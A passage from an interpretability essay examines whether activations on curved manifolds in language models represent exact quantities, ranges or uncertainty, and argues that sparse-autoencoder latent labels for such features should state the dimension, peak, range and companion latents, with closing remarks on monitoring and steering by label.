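Burge and two colleagues reply that the number sense could represent a kind of pure magnitude that measures how many members a group has. Clarke and Beck answer that this kind of pure magnitude just is natural number. If they are right, the two sides disagree about little more than what to call it.

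The distinction is still useful for networks. Haiku's curve seems to represent a number of characters, because line breaks depend on the number of characters in a line, regardless of how many words or tokens they form. Burge's original proposal better fits the attention heads that count down in Llama, since they seem to use one scale for lengths in different units.

### A character count with an error of five

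Suppose a network's estimates of the character count have unbiased, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 5 characters. This is close to the measured error of the probes for Haiku's count, although that figure reflects the quality of the probes as well as the model. If two lines differ by *d* characters and the errors are independent, the difference between their estimates has an average of *d* and a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²) ≈ 7.07. The probability that the estimates are in the right order is therefore Φ(*d*/7.07):

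- For lines 1 character apart: Φ(0.14) ≈ 56 per cent
- For lines 10 characters apart: Φ(1.41) ≈ 92 per cent

The 56 per cent figure for neighbouring counts is better than chance, and about 300 comparisons would usually be enough to show it. Averaging 100 independent estimates for each line would cut the noise to a tenth and raise the figure to 92 per cent. Averaging wouldn't change the individual activations, so it presumably wouldn't change their content either. The 56 per cent figure therefore doesn't show that the network can represent a difference of ten characters but not a difference of one.

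The figures also depend on the assumption that the errors are independent. If the network compares two places in the same line, it may overestimate both counts by the same amount and still put them in the right order.

Setting an accuracy threshold doesn't determine how precise the content is. The network would order lines correctly 75 per cent of the time if they were 4.8 characters apart and 90 per cent of the time if they were 9.1 characters apart, but nothing about the network makes either distance the smallest difference it can represent.

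All the accounts of content fit the same figures, because the network would make the same mistakes whether it compared two exact estimates, the midpoints of two ranges or the peaks of two bell curves. The accounts differ on how often individual activations are accurate. If each activation represents an exact count, only about 8 per cent are accurate to within half a character. If each represents a range of 5 characters on either side of the estimate, about 68 per cent are accurate, and with 10 characters on either side, about 95 per cent are.

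Making the network right most of the time is a poor reason to choose a range, because the range "1 to 150" would make it right every time, and we would then learn nothing about the line from the activations. Clarke and Beck warn against inventing contents to fit a system's errors, which they compare to overfitting in statistics. For example, suppose we said that when a misplaced "@@" disrupts Haiku's counting, the model correctly represents the number of characters since the last line break or "@@". We could then no longer explain why the model breaks the line in the wrong place.

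### Representing spread as well as value

A noisy network need not represent its own uncertainty, just as old bathroom scales don't show how much their needle wobbles. Sarfati and colleagues give an example of what a representation of uncertainty might look like. They gave Llama 3.2 1B lists of numbers to continue, and varied both the average and the standard deviation of the lists. Activations for lists with averages from 300 to 700 and a standard deviation of 100 formed one curve. Activations for lists with an average of 500 and standard deviations from 20 to 200 formed another, roughly at right angles to the first.

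Noise alone wouldn't explain the second curve. If the model represented only the average, a more varied list might scatter the activations more widely along the first curve, but it wouldn't move them steadily in a new direction.

The two curves resemble Halberda's two signals, an estimate and a measure of uncertainty, but the curves aren't completely separate. Sarfati and colleagues couldn't reconstruct the activations for every combination of average and spread by adding a shift for one to a shift for the other.

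The second curve also might not represent uncertainty. The spread of the numbers is a fact about the list, like the average, and one can be certain that a list is highly varied. After 100 numbers with a standard deviation of 100, an ideal forecaster who knew the spread would be uncertain about the average with a standard deviation of about 10. The standard deviation of the forecast for the next number would be √(100² + 10²) ≈ 100.5. Nearly all of this comes from the variation among the numbers, so the width of the model's predictions reveals very little about its uncertainty over the average.

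Sarfati and colleagues got more direct evidence when they changed the average of the numbers from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers and kept the standard deviation at 100. The average of the model's predictions soon reached the new value, but their spread widened and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. Because the numbers were no more varied than before, the researchers interpret the widening as uncertainty about what the data represent. The model might instead have been treating the old and new numbers as one varied list, but pooling them all would have kept the average of its predictions much closer to 300 at first.

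They also steered activations in the last layer to move the average of the model's predictions from 300 towards 700. When they moved an activation in a straight line, the predictions were much too spread out by the time their average reached 500. When they moved it along the curve, the standard deviation stayed close to 100. They also tried steering with linear probes, following the curve that the probes form, but this kept the spread about the same only for averages between 300 and 500.

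The wide predictions on the straight path might be a hedge between 300 and 700. An equal mixture of the predictions for those two values has an average of 500 and a standard deviation of √(100² + 200²) ≈ 224. It also has two peaks, whereas a single broad peak would suggest a list with an average of 500 and highly varied numbers. The full set of predicted probabilities could distinguish these possibilities, but the standard deviation alone can't.

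All this steering took place in the last layer, where the model only has to turn the activation into a prediction. The steering shows that activations can encode a value and a spread in a way that affects the output, but not that the model uses the spread in further calculations.

### Halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday

An obvious candidate for the content of an activation halfway between those for 300 and 700 is 500, since a list can have that average. It is less clear what a point midway between those for Tuesday and Wednesday represents, because there is no day between them.

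The point halfway between those for Tuesday and Wednesday might represent a time. If each day's point stands for the middle of that day, the midpoint would stand for midnight. It might instead represent the day as equally likely to be Tuesday or Wednesday. Or it might represent nothing, just as a gear lever halfway between second and third selects no gear. Clarke and Beck point out that a continuous vehicle can have discrete contents, so a position between two points needn't have a content between theirs.

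The existing steering experiments don't distinguish between these interpretations. Near the end of the network, an activation between the two days makes both names likely. We would expect this from a hedge, but also from a representation of midnight if the model has to answer with the name of a day. In early layers, where the output changes in steps, most positions between the two points seem to count simply as Tuesday or as Wednesday. Only a narrow region around the boundary would then need one of the three interpretations.

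A question about time could distinguish these interpretations. If the model can answer such questions for ordinary days, researchers could move its activation for the day to the midpoint between Tuesday and Wednesday and ask what day it will be twelve hours later. If the midpoint represents midnight, the model should answer Wednesday. If it represents uncertainty about which of the two days it is, with every time of day equally likely, the model should give Wednesday a probability of one half and Tuesday and Thursday one quarter each. If it represents nothing, the answers may be erratic or unrelated to either day.

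The point midway between 42 and 43 on the character-count curve raises a similar question, because no line has 42.5 characters. Clarke and Beck cite evidence that people can use the number sense to choose the better of two gambles by comparing ratios, and conclude that the number sense represents fractions. Ball objects that the evidence shows only that it represents ratios. As Clarke and Beck explain the objection, a half and a quarter can be added as numbers, but the ratios 1:2 and 1:4 can't. They welcome the suggestion to test whether the number sense can add fractions.

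The same kind of test would work for a network. If a model used the midpoint as the average length of several lines, and calculated that ten such lines total 425 characters, it would be using the midpoint to represent 42.5. If the midpoint only made the model uncertain whether a word fits on the line, the midpoint would be more like a hedge between 42 and 43.

### Experiments that would separate the accounts

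Noise and limited resolution are the easiest to tell apart, because averaging the activations from many texts cancels most of the noise. If the averages for 42 and 43 characters still differ, the network's resolution is finer than researchers would infer from the errors on single texts. If the two averages are the same no matter how many texts are included, the network doesn't distinguish the two counts at that layer.

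Researchers need to look at a network's predictions on single texts to find out whether it represents uncertainty. Suppose lines have at most 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word needs 7, so it just fits. A network that treats a noisy estimate of the current length as exact will predict a line break with confidence when the estimate is above 43, and no break with confidence otherwise. If the estimates are normally distributed around 42 with a standard deviation of 5, it will predict a break on 42 per cent of texts. A network without noise that represents this same distribution would give a break a probability of 42 per cent on every text. The average prediction is the same for both networks, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

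Hedging on single texts is not quite enough to show that the activation represents uncertainty, because a network could learn to be cautious by a fixed amount. The caution would then be in its weights, and the activation could still represent an exact count. The researchers would need to vary how reliable the estimate is, perhaps by filling some lines with rare tokens whose lengths the model doesn't know well. Suppose the activations for these lines differed in a consistent way, and adding that difference to the activation for an ordinary line made the model more hesitant without changing its best estimate. The activation would then carry information about uncertainty that the model uses.

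An even better test would give the model two pieces of evidence. People do something like this when they judge an object's length by both sight and touch. If one source suggests 40 with a standard deviation of 5 and an independent source suggests 50 with a standard deviation of 10, the best combined estimate is

(40/5² + 50/10²) / (1/5² + 1/10²) = 42

If the standard deviations are swapped, the best estimate is 48. Researchers could change only the part of the activations that seems to represent uncertainty and see whether the model's answer moves from 42 towards 48. Such a shift would be strong evidence that the model represents how reliable each estimate is, because ordinary noise doesn't give later layers information about which source is more reliable.

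Vague content needs a different test, in which the text gives the exact value. A text could state that a meeting is on Wednesday and ask whether that is early in the week. If the model assigns nearly all its probability to Wednesday when asked for the day, but splits it between yes and no on the question, it treats Wednesday as a borderline case of "early in the week". Researchers could then look for an activation that has the same effects when a text says only that a meeting is early in the week. If that activation only encodes probabilities for Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, it may represent uncertainty about the day rather than anything vague.

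An exact content is hardest to distinguish from a range centred on the same value. If later layers respond in the same way to every count from 40 to 45, we can reasonably say that the activation represents that range. But if every small movement along the curve has a small effect, we can describe it either as a move from 42 to 43 or as a move from "37 to 47" to "38 to 48". The two descriptions then differ only in whether an estimate of 43 for a line of 42 counts as a mistake. In line breaking, being off by one matters only when the next word almost exactly fills the line, so whether the estimate counts as a mistake for the model's task varies from case to case.

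## What a label for a feature on a manifold can truthfully say

Suppose an SAE latent is active on texts about Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, and most active on those about Tuesday. A language model given only the strongest examples will probably label it "Tuesday". The label is useful because it names the day that activates the latent most strongly, but anyone who relies on it won't expect the latent to respond to Monday.

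### How labels on a manifold go wrong

The label "Tuesday" names only one value in the range the latent covers. Whether a scoring test reveals this depends on its texts. Suppose the test uses 60 texts that activate the latent, 20 for each of three days, and 60 that mention no day. Someone who goes by the label will sort only 80 of the 120 correctly. If all 60 active texts are about Tuesday, the same person will sort all 120 correctly. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) reports that a latent's strongest examples are often very similar to one another, which leads the labelling model to describe their shared wording. To correct this, the study adds five random active texts to the five strongest.

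A label can also leave out the dimension. If a latent peaks at about 21 °C and its label is "pleasant weather", we can't tell from the label how the latent will respond at 26 °C. The labels for Goodfire's curve of rhyming words have this fault, since they mention particular words and spellings but don't mention rhyme. Surface patterns such as rhyme may be especially easy to miss. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three interpretability researchers check automatic labels for latents in Gemma-2-9B, and one found surface patterns easier to overlook than patterns of meaning.

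Separate labels can make parts of one range look like unrelated concepts. Someone who found Goodfire's latents for cold weather and extreme heat in a list of thousands would have no reason to think they lie on the same temperature curve.

Kim and colleagues found a similar problem with spelling. One latent was active on words that start with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own latent. Each label was accurate, and the odd division became visible only when a researcher compared the two latents' examples. Such arbitrary splits seemed rare, affecting between 18 and 57 of the 16,384 latents, depending on the researcher. Many latents could still share a curve. By default, Kim and colleagues compared only latents whose directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.40. On the idealised weekday circle, that would include Monday and Tuesday (0.62) but not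 Monday and Wednesday (−0.22). The researchers would also have counted a split between Tuesday and Wednesday as meaningful rather than arbitrary.

Labels are most misleading when they name a topic but the examples share only a position. A latent for the middle of a line is active on whatever words are there, and by chance several of its strongest examples may be about cooking. People find such patterns easily. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues, who showed annotators the sentences with the highest values along random directions in the language model BERT. The annotators found a pattern for 82 per cent of the directions, compared with 14 per cent of random sets of sentences. One of BERT's own coordinates received three confident but incompatible descriptions, each based on a different collection of texts. The sentences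 probably did have something in common, because nearby activations often come from similar texts, but this doesn't show that the direction represents what they share.

### Labels for latents that track position

Specialists have trouble with position too. When Gurnee and colleagues first looked at the latents behind line breaking in Haiku, they found dozens that seemed vaguely related to line breaks and couldn't tell them apart by reading examples. The differences became clear only when they tested the latents on texts with controlled line widths.

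In part of their counting study, Viacheslav Sinii and Nikita Balagansky of T-Tech compared measurements of this kind with automatic labels. They examined SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-2, using 1,000 web documents wrapped into lines of up to 150 characters. In each model, they chose the layer where a linear probe recovered the character count best, averaged each latent's strength at each count, and ranked the latents by how much this average varied across counts.

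Many of the top latents had hill-shaped response curves. One in Llama peaked near 62 characters and one in Gemma near 69, and the peaks of the top 20 latents in each model covered almost the whole line. In Llama and Gemma, the directions of the selected latents together closely reproduced the counting curve. But the latents' descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public website about latents, often only partly matched their response curves, and T-Tech concludes that interpreting the latents still requires the curves.

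T-Tech didn't score the match numerically, so we can't tell how bad the labels are. Some of the mismatch may also come from a difference in texts. If the labelling model was given mostly ordinary web text, with few lines of fixed width, a label could fairly describe what activates the latent there and still omit its role in counting.

The labelling procedure makes position hard to find. A labelling model would have to count characters to detect that its examples all come 62 characters into a line, and the examples may not include the start of the line. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, each example contains one target token and at most 32 tokens before it, or roughly 130 characters at about four characters per token. The start of the line would therefore usually be missing from the examples for a latent that peaks 140 characters into a line.

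Researchers can search for position directly instead. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues did this for frequently active latents in Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025). They calculated the rank correlation between an activation's component along each latent's direction and the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text. They classified a latent as tracking position if the correlation was above 0.4 or below −0.4. This works for latents that rise or fall steadily, but a latent that peaks in the middle of a line and falls off symmetrically on both sides would have a rank correlation of about zero. T-Tech ranked latents by variance for this reason.

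A label based on a good correlation may still name slightly the wrong dimension. Some of the latents that Sun and colleagues found through their correlation with distance from the last line break didn't respond when the researchers inserted extra line breaks for formatting. "Position in the paragraph" is therefore a better label for them than "distance from the last line break".

Sun and colleagues also found latents for which any fixed topic label would be wrong. One pair of latents with opposite directions seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. When the researchers steered with this pair, a language model judged 4 per cent of the results unclear when comparing them with examples from the same text, but 71 per cent when the examples came from other texts. The latents may track which of a text's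 main ideas is current, although Sun and colleagues can't rule out some abstract property that all the texts share.

Few studies score labels on how strongly a latent responds, but *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) does so for models that control robots. Across 261 video clips, scores based on the labels had an average rank correlation of 0.46 with the latents' actual response strengths. Some labels were accurate but not specific to their latent. One, about moving an object, scored 0.97 on a test of whether it separated clips with strong responses from clips with weak ones, but labels for other latents scored 0.92 on the same clips. These latents aren't known to lie on a curve, but neighbouring latents on a curve would have the same problem, since a label for one partly fits the next.

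### Three weekday labels, rewritten

For example, three latents on the idealised weekday circle could be labelled "Tuesday", "midweek" and "Wednesday and Thursday". The first points towards Tuesday, the second towards Wednesday, and the third halfway between Wednesday and Thursday. Each latent's strength is the dot product of the activation and the latent's direction, minus a cut-off of 0.1, or zero if the result is negative.

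| Label | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tuesday" | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "midweek" | 0 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Wednesday and Thursday" | 0 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |

The "Tuesday" and "midweek" latents have response curves of exactly the same shape, one day apart, although one label names a day and the other a period. A better label would give the dimension, the peak, the range and the companion latents, meaning those that are active with it:

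- **"Tuesday"** becomes "position in the week; peaks on Tuesday; active from Monday to Wednesday; joined by the 'midweek' latent on Tuesday and Wednesday, and by the 'Wednesday and Thursday' latent on the same days, weakly on Tuesday".
- **"Midweek"** becomes "position in the week; peaks on Wednesday; active from Tuesday to Thursday; joined by the 'Tuesday' latent on Tuesday and Wednesday, and by the 'Wednesday and Thursday' latent throughout".
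- **"Wednesday and Thursday"** becomes "position in the week; peaks between Wednesday and Thursday; active from Tuesday to Friday, but weakly on those two days; joined by the 'midweek' latent until Thursday and the 'Tuesday' latent until Wednesday".

The old label, "Tuesday", would lead us to expect the latent to be inactive on Monday. The new one would lead us to expect it to be active on Monday, though less than on Tuesday, and inactive on Thursday. The two labels might still get nearly the same ordinary score. Predicting a strength of 1 for Tuesday and 0 for every other day still gives a correlation of about 0.75 with the latent's real strengths.

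The companion latents make it possible to work out the day. A strength of 0.52 on the "Tuesday" latent could mean Monday, Wednesday or a faint Tuesday, whose activation is closer than usual to the centre of the circle. The "midweek" latent would be at 0 for Monday, 0.90 for Wednesday and 0.29 for the faint Tuesday. None of the three old labels would lead anyone to make this comparison.

Researchers also have to decide how to measure a range. *Capsule Lens* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) describes where a concept's activations lie using a central direction, the largest angle from it and a range of lengths. These regions contained 94 per cent of new examples on average, but for concepts in images they contained almost as many examples of other things. A range that includes every value at which a latent is active could be similarly uninformative. Researchers could instead report the values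 at which the latent reaches half its peak. By that measure, the third latent's range is just Wednesday and Thursday, as its old label suggests.

Existing ways of writing and testing labels don't quite suit the new form. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) offers a structured language for labels, with components for exact tokens, word forms, categories of meaning and contexts, but not for a peak in an ordered range. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a test in which a language model uses a label to write some texts that should activate the latent strongly and others that should activate it weakly, and the score is the difference in average strength. For the "Tuesday" latent, Tuesday and Saturday texts would differ by 0.90, but Tuesday and Monday texts by only 0.38, so a label would score higher if it led the model to choose Saturday over Monday for the weak texts. A better test would compare predicted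 and actual strengths for all seven days. Comparisons of old and new labels should also keep the rest of the procedure the same, since *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in label scores to choices in the pipeline.

### In defence of short labels

A short label can be true without being complete, just as "near the station" can be true of a house without giving its full address. For example, "35 to 55 characters" is true of one of the count latents in Haiku. Gurnee and colleagues call these latents "approximate local coordinates" on the curve.

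Another defence of short labels is that researchers often don't know the dimension. To measure a response curve, they need texts that vary along the dimension, so they must already have some idea of what it is. Gurnee and colleagues say this is straightforward for known quantities such as character counts, but hard for more complex concepts. This difficulty is the best reason to keep short labels as a first step.

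But researchers can look for related latents before they can name the dimension. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) treats each latent as on or off, measures how much one latent's state reveals about another's, and links the top 1 per cent of pairs. This produced 814 groups of at least four latents. A label could list the other latents in the group and leave the dimension blank until someone had tested it. But the list would hold only for texts like those the researchers used. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) found that adding an adjective to a noun can switch off many of the latents that were active for the noun alone.

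Many latents may also not lie on a manifold, and a peak and range would add nothing to a label such as "Arabic script". In the study by Kim and colleagues, researchers judged that 45 to 51 per cent of latents had good automatic labels. That figure is rough because each researcher gave final verdicts on only about a hundred latents, and an often inaccurate classifier extended those verdicts to the rest. It also doesn't show how many of the good labels leave out a dimension.

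### Which atomist claims remain

We should drop the general rule that a unit's correct label names a value or a small range but not the dimension (the narrow-label claim). It may be right for the Golden Gate Bridge feature, but it is wrong for the count latents in Haiku. This is because "35 to 55" is informative only if one knows what the model is counting, and because the model compares counts in the same way all along the curve.

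The unit-vehicle claim, that single units do the representing, needs qualifying because a latent on a curve usually gives only a rough range, and the ends of that range may depend on the SAE rather than the network.

Listing a latent's companions is consistent with semantic atomism, the claim that the latent's content is independent of theirs, though nothing here proves that claim. Similarly, a sailor may need two landmarks to work out where a ship is, even though neither landmark's position depends on the other's.

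### Monitoring and steering by label

On a curve, a latent can become less active as the quantity it tracks increases, though people who monitor a model with a single latent usually assume the opposite. Bhalla and colleagues found a group of latents for political bias in Llama. If these latents divide the range as the temperature latents do, one that responds to moderate bias could be inactive on an extremely biased text, and an alarm that depended on it would miss the most serious cases. A monitor should use the whole group and be tested on texts from the entire range.

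Monitors can also miss texts that fit the label. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) shows eight latents whose labels scored above 0.9 but which didn't activate on any of the new passages that a language model wrote to match those labels. Three may have failed to activate because the passages began with the relevant words. The other five suggest that a label can accurately describe the texts that activate a latent even if the latent doesn't activate on many similar texts.

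Labels are even less reliable for steering, because they usually describe only what activates a latent. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a latent labeled "references to coffee" that actually responds to the token "coff" and makes that token more likely in the output. Latents with the same label in other layers behaved differently.

On a curve, steering can go wrong even if the label is correct. Suppose a text is about Thursday, and a researcher adds the "Tuesday" latent's direction at a strength of 1. On the idealised circle, the activation then points exactly towards Wednesday, halfway between the two. At a strength of 10, it points within 6 degrees of Tuesday but is almost ten times as far from the centre as normal. To reach Tuesday at the usual distance, the researcher must remove the Thursday component as well as add the Tuesday one, either by changing several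 latents together or by moving the activation along the curve directly.
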